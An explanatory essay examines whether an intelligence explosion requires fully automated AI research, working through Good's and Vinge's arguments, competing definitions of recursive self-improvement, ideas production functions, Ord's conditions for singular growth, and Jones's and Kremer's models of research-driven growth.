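# Does an Intelligence Explosion Require Fully Automated Research? The Argument and the Alternatives

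## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems help to improve AI, each improved system speeds up the next improvement, and progress becomes much faster than its historical pace. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their group includes the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced AI systems. The idea is about sixty years old. One strong version claims that progress can become effectively infinite only if machines, not people, drive research.

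### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the ordinary observation that technology helps to make better technology. Better computer chips, for instance, run better tools for designing chips.

The next premise is that human researchers limit the pace of research. They have limited working hours, take decades to raise and train, and have to absorb one another's results before building on them. A laboratory that produced a thousand times as many findings would not make progress a thousand times faster if people still had to read the findings, judge them and decide what to try next.

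As long as every advance depends on human researchers, their number and speed limit the pace of progress. Exceeding that limit requires nonhuman researchers. Software could fill the role because a company can copy it, run it faster and use each improved version to help develop the next. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They concentrate on software because a new model can be used for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

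If machines never take over research, four other outcomes are possible:

- Progress may meet a ceiling, a best possible level of the technology that no further research can exceed.
- Progress may settle at a steady linear rate, adding about the same absolute amount every year.
- Progress may keep compounding, but only at a rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.
- Progress may stall or decline, because people stop adding to the technology or fail to maintain what they have.

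These can happen in sequence. Growth that depends on a rising number of researchers could stall once that number stops rising. A ceiling, if there is one, would stop machine researchers as well as human ones.

### Good and Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

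Much of Good's argument rests on defining his machine as better than people at everything, which lets it take over all of research at once. The passage doesn't consider a machine that can do only half of it. Good also asserts, without deriving it, that better machines lead to an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers later wrote out the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the research organisation METR, includes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection of definitions from 1965 onwards. Someone who expects diminishing returns to research can reject the proportionality thesis and still accept that Good's machine is possible.

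The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its other famous form, in a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will be much more rapid", and that it would probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. But he did not think the greater intelligence had to be a machine. He listed four routes to it:

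- computers that become superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge used the name Intelligence Amplification for enhancing human intelligence through networks and interfaces. He thought this was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems "have already been solved". His suggested projects ranged from mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments to direct links between brains and computers. This leaves a gap in the last step of the argument, because if the obstacle is the limited pace of ordinary human minds, enhancing those minds might also overcome it. Research would then move faster than ordinary human minds allow, with people still taking part.

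In his 1993 paper, Vinge also described what would happen if the runaway never came. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the complex design work needed to sustain it. The result would probably look like a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress". Without superhuman minds, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

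### Necessary, sufficient, likely

Three claims about full automation are often made together, but evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. Full automation means that machines perform every research task, so progress needs no human work. Under partial automation, machines perform some of the tasks and people perform the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures automation as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, so full automation is a share of 100%.

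Even 100% automation has degrees. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose terms Cunningham also collects, distinguishes three. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely keep it going without people, though people could still be contributing a great deal. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would slow it more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity.

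The argument above is meant to establish that an explosion requires full automation. Good did not claim this, since he wrote only about what follows once the machine exists. The claim assumes that whatever work people keep will hold back all the rest. Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*, a blog post from the period when GPT-4 was a leading model, disputes this and calls the usual two-phase picture, with humans doing all the research and then a superintelligence doing all of it, "too all-or-nothing". In its account, researchers hand a small part of their work to current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation takes on more of the work, and the field moves faster with each round. Much of the acceleration could then come before the last human task disappears. The economist Charles Jones takes a position in between. In a passage on economic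 growth that Cunningham excerpts, he writes that acceleration requires automating "the vast majority" of the weak links, meaning the tasks that slow down everything else.

I. J. Good had no doubt that full automation would be enough to cause an explosion. His claim assumes that the growing machine workforce will speed up progress more than other factors slow it down. Chan and colleagues name four such frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. Full automation removes the hard-to-automate tasks by definition, but the other three frictions remain.

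The remaining claim is that full automation is likely. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Forecasts of this kind are about what machines will be able to do. They leave open how fast progress would go afterwards, what companies will choose to do, and what governments will let them do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that people might keep working in research because of regulation or slow adoption, even if AI could match them at equal cost.

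A person can hold almost any combination of these views. Someone might think full automation is both necessary and likely, but expect no explosion because research gets harder too quickly. Someone else might expect an explosion even though they think full automation is unlikely, because partial automation is enough.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Much of the current discussion uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, popularised as an extension of Good's argument. People disagree about what it covers. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet". A research note from METR places their definition at one end of a range. At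 the other end it places the usage of Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and others, who apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research. According to the note, other people use the term only when the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

The looser usage is also common inside the industry. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from deeplearning.ai, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. In May 2026, a month before Favaro and Clark published their definition, Axios applied the phrase to signs that AI was helping speed up AI development at Anthropic. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity rises at a compounding rate. In the research literature, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*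 and found a vocabulary that "conflates fundamentally different ambitions".

The definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) can settle the question without any evidence. If RSI means full automation, then it requires full automation by definition, but if it means any feedback, it is already here and shows nothing about an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about self-sustaining acceleration, in which a technology's growth rate rises as the technology improves while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. Those inputs must stay fixed because a company that makes faster progress by doubling its staff and chips has not shown that AI is driving the acceleration.

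An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that continues through very large gains in capability before reaching some limit. Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, but a process that fell well short of that could still compress years of progress into months.

### The ideas production function

Economists have an equation for the rate at which research produces progress, the ideas production function. The version that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI goes back to work by Jones in 1995:

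dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which in AI means algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the training computation, A has doubled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A is rising.

L is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallel-work parameter. Doubling the researchers doubles progress when λ is 1 but less than doubles it when λ is below 1, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

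The difficulty parameter, β (beta), sets how quickly proportional progress gets harder as A rises. A team of constant size produces the same percentage growth indefinitely if β is zero, but its percentage growth falls as the technology advances if β is above zero, and falls faster when β is larger.

Suppose 100 researchers work on a technology whose level, A, is 10,000 in arbitrary units, and λ and β are both 0.5. The square root of 100 is 10 and the square root of 10,000 is 100, so A rises by 10 × 100 = 1,000 units a year, or 10%. With 400 researchers, A rises by 20 × 100 = 2,000 units a year, or 20%, so quadrupling the team only doubles the growth rate. If the original 100 researchers work on a technology that has already reached 40,000, they add 10 × 200 = 2,000 units a year. That is twice as many units as they added at 10,000, but only 5% growth. Getting back to 10% at that level takes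 400 researchers.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the research effort that produced it. In the example, it starts at 0.1 percentage points of growth per researcher. At the higher level of technology, it is 0.05 points for the team of 100 and 0.025 for the team of 400. Harder problems halve productivity and crowding halves it again, for a total fall of three quarters. On a logarithmic scale, each accounts for half of the decline.

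The return to research, r, is λ divided by β. It is the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1% more research effort. Here r is 1, so four times the research effort supports four times the level of technology at the same 10% growth rate.

Automation enters the equation through L. Under partial automation, L combines human and machine work, and the result depends on how easily one can replace the other. Under full automation, L is machine work alone, so it can grow as the machines improve. Treating all this work as a single quantity is a considerable simplification. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to a benchmark model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, known for his work on OpenAI's early GPT models.

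Under this equation, the case for non-human researchers also depends on β being positive, an assumption the verbal argument leaves unstated. If β were negative, each advance would make further proportional progress easier, and a fixed team of people could produce accelerating growth without machine researchers. When β is positive, a fixed team's percentage growth slows, so acceleration requires a growing L, and machine researchers are the obvious way for L to grow along with the technology. But a positive β also counts against Good's "unquestionably", because the machines would face the same increasingly difficult problems.

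## What would it mean for progress to become effectively infinite?

Literally infinite progress would mean that a technology passes every finite level by some particular date. Hardly anyone who studies intelligence explosions expects that. The looser phrase "effectively infinite" can mean any of three things:

- a mathematical singularity, in which the curve of progress becomes vertical at a finite date
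- progress too fast for people to follow, whatever the shape of the curve
- a very large jump that takes little time and ends at some limit

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Writers who predict a date for "the singularity" can mean either. The economists read Vinge as predicting Type II, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who put the date around 2045, as expecting Type I. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put both types at the upper end of AI's possible effects on growth, which range down to slower or even negative growth.

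The argument about machine researchers requires only a large, finite jump in progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, describes decades of development happening in years or months. Singularities still matter because many models of an intelligence explosion use equations that have one, and because the conditions for a singularity show what would have to drive the acceleration.

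### Growth under a power law

The standard equation is

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the level of technology on the modeller's chosen scale, k sets the overall pace, and p sets how strongly the speed of progress depends on the level already reached. The ideas production function takes this form with p = 1 − β if research effort is constant. It also takes this form if machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers and the effective number of machine researchers rises in proportion to A. In that case p = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ > β.

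When p is 0, x rises by the same amount every year, so growth is linear. When p is 1, the speed of progress is proportional to x and growth is exponential. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When p is above 1, each gain in x raises the percentage growth rate, and x reaches infinity in a finite time.

To find the date, write p as 1 + ε, where ε (epsilon) is the excess over 1. The growth rate g is dx/dt divided by x, which equals k·x^ε. Moving all the x terms to one side of the equation and integrating from today's level, x₀, gives

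(x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε)) / ε = k·t

As x grows without limit, x^(−ε) shrinks to zero, and the time needed approaches

t* = 1 / (ε·k·x₀^ε) = 1 / (ε·g)

The last step works because k·x₀^ε is today's growth rate. If a technology is improving by 10% a year and ε is 0.5, the singularity is 1 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 20 years away. The growth rate reaches 20% after ten years, 40% after fifteen and 200% after nineteen. The date is very sensitive to ε, and an ε of 0.1 would put it 100 years away.

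The table compares this curve with three others. All start at a level of 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year. The S-curve is close to an exponential at first, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling, set here at 5.

| Curve | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 19 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| S-curve, ceiling at 5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
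| Exponential (p = 1) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Singular (p = 1.5) | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

After five years the four curves are between 1.5 and 1.8, so noisy measurements could easily hide the differences between them. The singular curve takes ten years to quadruple and then grows a hundredfold in the next nine.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

When growth follows a power law, dx/dt = x^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, where x becomes infinite in finite time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on the equation's particular form. He replaces x^p with a general function, dx/dt = f(x), and asks which functions lead to a singularity.

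Growth eventually overtakes every exponential if f(x)/x rises without limit, provided that f(x) stays positive so that x keeps rising. A singularity requires more. The time needed to climb a small step is the height of the step divided by the speed, f(x), at that level. Adding up all the steps from today's level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dx / f(x), taken from x₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, x reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(x) = x² and a starting level of 1, the total is 1. For f(x) = x, the total is a logarithm, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

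The function x·log x falls between the two. The proportional growth rate of x is then log x, which keeps rising, so x eventually outruns every exponential. The result is doubly exponential growth, in which log x itself grows exponentially. The time needed to reach a given value of x rises as log(log x), which increases extremely slowly but without limit, so x is finite at every date.

For practical purposes, this can be just as dramatic as a singularity. Suppose growth of this kind also starts at 10% a year, on a scale where log x is 1 at the start. Technology is then about 5.6 times its starting level after ten years, 33 times after fifteen and 295 times after nineteen. It is ahead of the singular curve in the table for the first eighteen years. After thirty years, it is roughly 190 million times its starting level, without a singularity.

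Ord accepts that only a narrow range of functions in this family of equations behaves this way. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. He finds the x·log x form plausible if its two factors have separate causes. For instance, x could be the number of AI researchers, with each one's productivity proportional to log x because they learn from each other's work. Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same form, partly because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But duplicated work or increasingly difficult problems could easily push growth out of this range, and Ord would treat such cases as "an interesting footnote" if the equations did not also leave out a delay.

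### The length of a generation

A differential equation assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose a generation always takes six months, and each one adds x² to x. Starting from 1, x is 2 after six months, 6 after a year, 42 after eighteen months and 1,806 after two years. It passes 3 million after two and a half years and 10 trillion after three. The continuous version of the same rule, with an ε of 1 and an initial growth rate of 100% per generation, would reach infinity after six months, when x in the stepped version has only doubled.

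A steeper rule wouldn't change this. Only a finite number of six-month generations can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is always finite. Growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date was unusual in the continuous equations, but it is normal when each generation takes six months.

The doubling time of x is a misleading guide to whether growth is singular. In this example, x doubles about every 17 days on average between the second year and the middle of the third, and the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. Yet there is no singularity, because each generation still takes six months. Singular growth requires the generation time itself to shrink towards zero, and to do so quickly enough.

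If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, so infinitely many generations fit into a year. The total can still be finite if the times shrink somewhat more slowly, but shrinking alone doesn't guarantee it. If the nth generation takes 6/n months, the times are 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. They become arbitrarily short, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many generations never fit into a finite period.

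Ord calls the requirement that the generation times have a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. He also requires that x eventually pass every finite level. His Singularity Theorem states that singular growth occurs if and only if both conditions hold. The improvements do not need to grow from one generation to the next. Adding 1 to x each time is enough if the generation times shrink fast enough. If they shrink only as 1/n, their total is infinite, so even multiplying x by 2^x each time is not enough.

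Ord retells a simple example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff devised in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and the researchers responsible are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. Ord points out that real chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital, and that there is a limit to how quickly a factory can produce a new generation of chips.

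*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar speed limit from a different model. It compares the boost that a gain in AI capability gives to later research with the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. When this number is above 1, the effect of a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. More research effort can speed up this growth, but only up to a maximum set by the delay before an improvement becomes useful for research. If the reproduction number is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of a small extra gain can at most double every six months, however much money and computing power a company adds.

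### Why modellers do not expect infinity

Ord is "not sure whether anyone working in this field" believes capability will actually reach infinity. Modellers use equations that go to infinity in finite time the way biologists use exponential equations to describe the early growth of a population that will later run short of space. Such an equation can fit well over many orders of magnitude, and help explain why growth is speeding up, before another factor limits it.

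A famous precedent is the 1960 paper *Doomsday*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. They fitted a power law to 24 estimates of past world population. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best fit had an ε of about 1. With that value, the formula above gives a 1960 growth rate of 1/66, or 1.5% a year, for a singularity 66 years away.

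According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe his own date. Yet his equation predicted population well for a while, and in 1994 the population was higher than it had predicted. Then, around 2000, growth fell below the curve. *End of the world in 2026?*, which fits the equation to newer data, says it failed because it has no term for finite resources. The equation's close fit to two thousand years of data and more than three decades of new observations did not show that growth would keep following the curve.

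Ord discusses two kinds of limit for AI. One is a ceiling on capability, which could come from hardware, algorithms, training data or the nature of intelligence. The other is a limit on speed, and he considers a minimum generation time a particularly likely cause. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around it. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of AI development, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

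Once the generation time stops falling, growth depends on how much each generation contributes. A fixed amount per generation gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible. In his account, human research produces exponential growth at first, and then automation shortens the generations, so the growth rate climbs. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster, until it levels off near a ceiling.

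Suppose, for illustration, that every generation improves the technology by 10%. With two-year generations, it grows by about 5% a year. With one-month generations, it grows by 214% a year and reaches a thousand times its starting level in about six years. The improvement per generation and the final growth rate are both far from infinite, but most people would call the result an explosion.

A model can produce an extremely abrupt transition without containing a singularity. In Burtsev's simulation, the jump is finite because the difficulty of research grows without limit as capability approaches a fixed frontier. He places human-level general AI halfway to the frontier and superintelligence four fifths of the way. Getting from one to the other takes 72 years without feedback from AI to research, but less than six months with his strongest feedback and a half-year delay. These figures are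 not a forecast, because he chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour and had no direct estimates of them.

Whether a quantity becomes infinite can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If a machine's reliability rises to 100%, its average time between failures goes to infinity, although nothing physically impossible has happened. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks tested, but such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently. Switching to a logarithmic scale, by contrast, can turn an exponential into a straight line but cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of x goes to infinity whenever x does.

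This makes a singularity very hard to recognise in advance. Suppose a measure of AI capability, x, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, x follows the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Yet a modeller using the power law would predict a singularity from the same three months of data. Whether one occurs depends on the whole of f(x), including levels of x that nobody has reached yet, so a finite run of data can't show whether a singularity is coming without a strong assumption about the shape of the function. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, since those would at least show how much room for acceleration is left.

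According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord in July, Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He is still concerned, because progress could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. If AI made all research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Does "too fast to follow" imply machine researchers?

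Even if people do all the research, ordinary exponential growth can make progress too fast for any one person to follow. If a technology improves at a continuously compounded rate of 10% a year, its annual gain in absolute terms will be about 148 times as large in fifty years as it is today. A reader who can absorb only a fixed amount each year will fall behind.

We also can't tell from acceleration alone whether people or AI did the research. Ord describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, larger populations produce more technology, and better technology supports larger populations. This feedback leads to singular growth even though people do all the research. Burtsev points out that abundant computing power or a large human workforce can produce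 rapid AI progress while the reproduction number is below 1, and that a self-amplifying process can start too slowly for anyone to notice.

"Too fast to follow" might instead mean that no group of people, however large and well organised, could keep up with the research. People could then hardly be doing all of it, but only because the definition already implies this. The research would also not have to be fully automated, because people could still be setting the goals or running some of the experiments.

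A literal singularity would require full automation, at least from some point onwards. If each new system has to wait even an hour for a person's decision, the generation time can never fall below an hour, and in that case Ord's theorem rules out singular growth. But training runs and chip factories also take time, so removing the people would probably not be enough to produce a singularity.

In a large but finite jump, the delay from a human step depends on how long the step takes. If each generation takes a month, an hour of human review per generation makes almost no difference. A week of review would stretch each generation from about 30 days to 37 and slow progress by roughly a fifth, but progress would still be far faster than with two-year generations. If people needed a year to check each new system, the review would almost entirely determine the pace.

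## How fast can progress go if people do the research?

If people do all the research, technology can keep improving exponentially, but its long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Charles Jones derived this result in 1995 from the ideas production function. Many growth models of the time implied that putting more people into research would permanently raise an economy's growth rate. But research effort had been rising for decades, and US growth had not sped up. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, reports that US output per person grew at a steady 1.8% a year over 125 years.

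### The growth formula

Dividing both sides of the ideas production function by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = L^λ / A^β

More researchers raise the top of the fraction, and harder problems raise the bottom. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, L^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at βg. The growth rate g can stay constant only if the two grow equally fast, so that λn = βg, which gives

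g = λn / β

The growth rate of technology, g, moves towards λn/β whether it starts above or below it. When g is higher than λn/β, problems get harder faster than the workforce can grow, so g falls. When g is lower, the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, so g rises.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3.1, close to the 3 that *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives for the whole US economy. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 1%/3.1, or 0.32%, a year and takes about 215 years to double. With 4% growth in researchers, technology improves by 1.29% a year and doubles in 54 years.

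A one-off increase in the number of researchers speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose a society doubles the share of its people who work in research and keeps it there. With λ at 1, the growth rate doubles at once, say from 1% to 2%. Faster progress then uses up the easier discoveries sooner, and growth slows again. In Jones's calculations, with β at 3, the growth rate takes 14 years to fall halfway back to 1%. Technology ends up about 26% more advanced than it would have been (the cube root of 2 is 1.26), but it grows no faster than before. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

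A permanent growth effect requires research effort to keep growing exponentially. The share of people in research can never exceed 100%, so the sustained growth has to come from population, which can grow exponentially because people reproduce in proportion to their numbers, at least while there is enough food and space. In the long run n is therefore the population growth rate, which caps the rate of exponential growth. With a constant population, growth slows towards zero. If β is 3.1 and the workforce is fixed, growth that starts at 1% a year would fall to 0.24% after a century.

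The cap, like the case for non-human researchers, depends on β being positive. If β were zero, ordinary population growth would be enough to make progress faster than exponential.

Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has discovered it, and ideas cross borders. Luxembourg, for example, benefits from research all over the world. Progress therefore depends on how many researchers worldwide are pushing the frontier forward, and a country with a fast-growing population won't necessarily get rich faster.

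### Where past growth came from

US incomes have grown by about 2% a year since 1950, but population growth of 1% would support only about 0.3% growth in technology. Jones attributes most of the income growth to changes that cannot continue indefinitely. His 2002 paper breaks down the growth of output per hour, and his 2022 review does a rougher calculation for output per person. The figures are percentage points of annual growth.

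| Source of growth | 2002 paper (1950–1993) | 2022 review (since the 1950s) |
|---|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Rising share of people in research | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Growing population | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| More of the population in work | not applicable | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and resources | not separated | 0.3 |
| Capital and other changes | 0.08 | 0 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.0 |

Population growth accounts for only about a sixth of the total in both columns. An alternative method in the 2002 paper gives a share of between 3% and 20%.

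Jones calculates the education figure by assuming that each extra year of schooling makes a worker 7% more productive. The average American adult had about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993. For research, he counted scientists and engineers in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their number grew by 4.8% a year, while total employment in those countries grew by 1.2% a year. Most of the increase in research effort therefore came from a rising share of workers doing research.

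One-off gains normally raise growth only temporarily. Jones argues that US growth looked steady because schooling and the share of people doing research kept rising at a fairly steady pace, so new boosts replaced the ones that faded. Once both stop rising, growth should fall towards the rate that population growth alone can support, which he estimates at 0.3% a year in his 2022 review.

Some of the slowdown may have begun. US schooling levelled off for people born after the 1970s. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the number of researchers grew 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 but only 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018. Adding China and Russia removes most of that drop in growth, though Jones is unsure how much Chinese research advanced the frontier and how much was catching up.

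The share of people who do research could keep rising for a long time. By OECD figures, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or about one person in 700. If the number of researchers grew by 4% a year and the population by 1%, it would take a little over 200 years for everyone to become a researcher. In practice the share would stop rising much earlier, but it could still be a temporary source of growth for generations.

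Jones calls the 2022 figures a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The split between population and the research share depends on the overall return to more researchers, which he sets at one third. He also cites two studies of historical migration that found returns between 0.7 and 1.3, though these may partly reflect activity moving between regions. With returns that high, 1% population growth would support income growth of 0.7% to 1.3% a year. The slowdown would be much milder, but population growth would still cap income growth.

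### When more technology meant more people

Jones's formula takes population growth as given, but *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) lets it depend on technology. Kremer's model of the feedback between the two is the main counterexample to the claim that faster-than-exponential growth requires non-human researchers.

The model combines two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when income per person is above a certain level, the population grows until crowding on a fixed amount of land pushes income back down. Better technology therefore increases the population but not income per person. The second is that each person's chance of inventing something is the same regardless of population size, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population.

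Kremer suggests one third as a generous figure for land's share of income in a poor farming economy. With that share, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people, so population grows three times as fast as technology. Since technology's growth rate is proportional to population, the population's growth rate is also proportional to its size. This is the power law with ε equal to 1, which has a singularity.

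Kremer's simplest version sets β to zero, but the feedback can also overcome a positive β. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by q%. Then L^λ rises by λq% and A^β by β%, so the growth rate increases if λq is greater than β. If q is 3 and λ is 1, growth accelerates as long as β is below 3, so Jones's modern estimate of about 3 would put the loop on the borderline. If land's share were a tenth, q would be 10, well above Jones's estimate, and growth would accelerate.

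Kremer's illustrative values are λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which give a return to research of 2, far above Jones's one third. He got them by treating 2% productivity growth and 1% population growth as the long-run state of modern economies. By Jones's accounting, most of that productivity growth was temporary, so Kremer's values probably overstate the return to research.

### Kremer's evidence

Kremer assembled data on world population growth over 37 periods, starting a million years ago. The annual growth rate rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people, and the fitted line passes almost exactly through zero. The last column below multiplies each year's population by that slope.

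| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth that followed | Growth from the fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.23% | 0.29% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The fit is rough, but the population growth rate rose about thirtyfold between the year 1 and the 1960s. It would have stayed the same if technology had improved at a constant rate and population had followed it.

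Kremer argues against another explanation for faster population growth, that new ideas built on earlier ones and the number of people made no difference. In the equation, this would need a β of about −3, so each doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War and its growth rate didn't rise by anything close to that.

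Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, with more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking matches the order of the regions' land areas, and Kremer calculates that the chance of such a match occurring at random is 1 in 120.

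The comparison covers only five regions, and they differed in much more than size. The model also gets some magnitudes wrong. When Kremer fitted it to the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, while the estimated density was 0.36. He suggests that differences in land quality or errors in the early population figures could explain part of the gap.

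### The dispute over the early data

Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 come from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who inferred the figures before 200 BC from archaeological and anthropological evidence. He argues that random errors would hide the pattern of larger populations growing faster, because underestimating the population in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast. He found similar results using three other sets of estimates, and when he left out the data from before 200 BC.

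Many later studies that seem to confirm the pattern are not independent of Kremer's. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that the economist Brad De Long estimated world output over the past million years by combining Kremer's population figures with modern income data. It also notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison, another standard source, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* therefore relies largely on the same early estimates when it finds, from De Long's series, that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy and the population.

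The same history can also fit a different explanation. Hanson (2000) used De Long's series to model growth as a sequence of roughly exponential modes, with jumps between them such as the arrival of farming and industry. In this model, growth speeds up over the long run, but this does not require a steady feedback from population to ideas.

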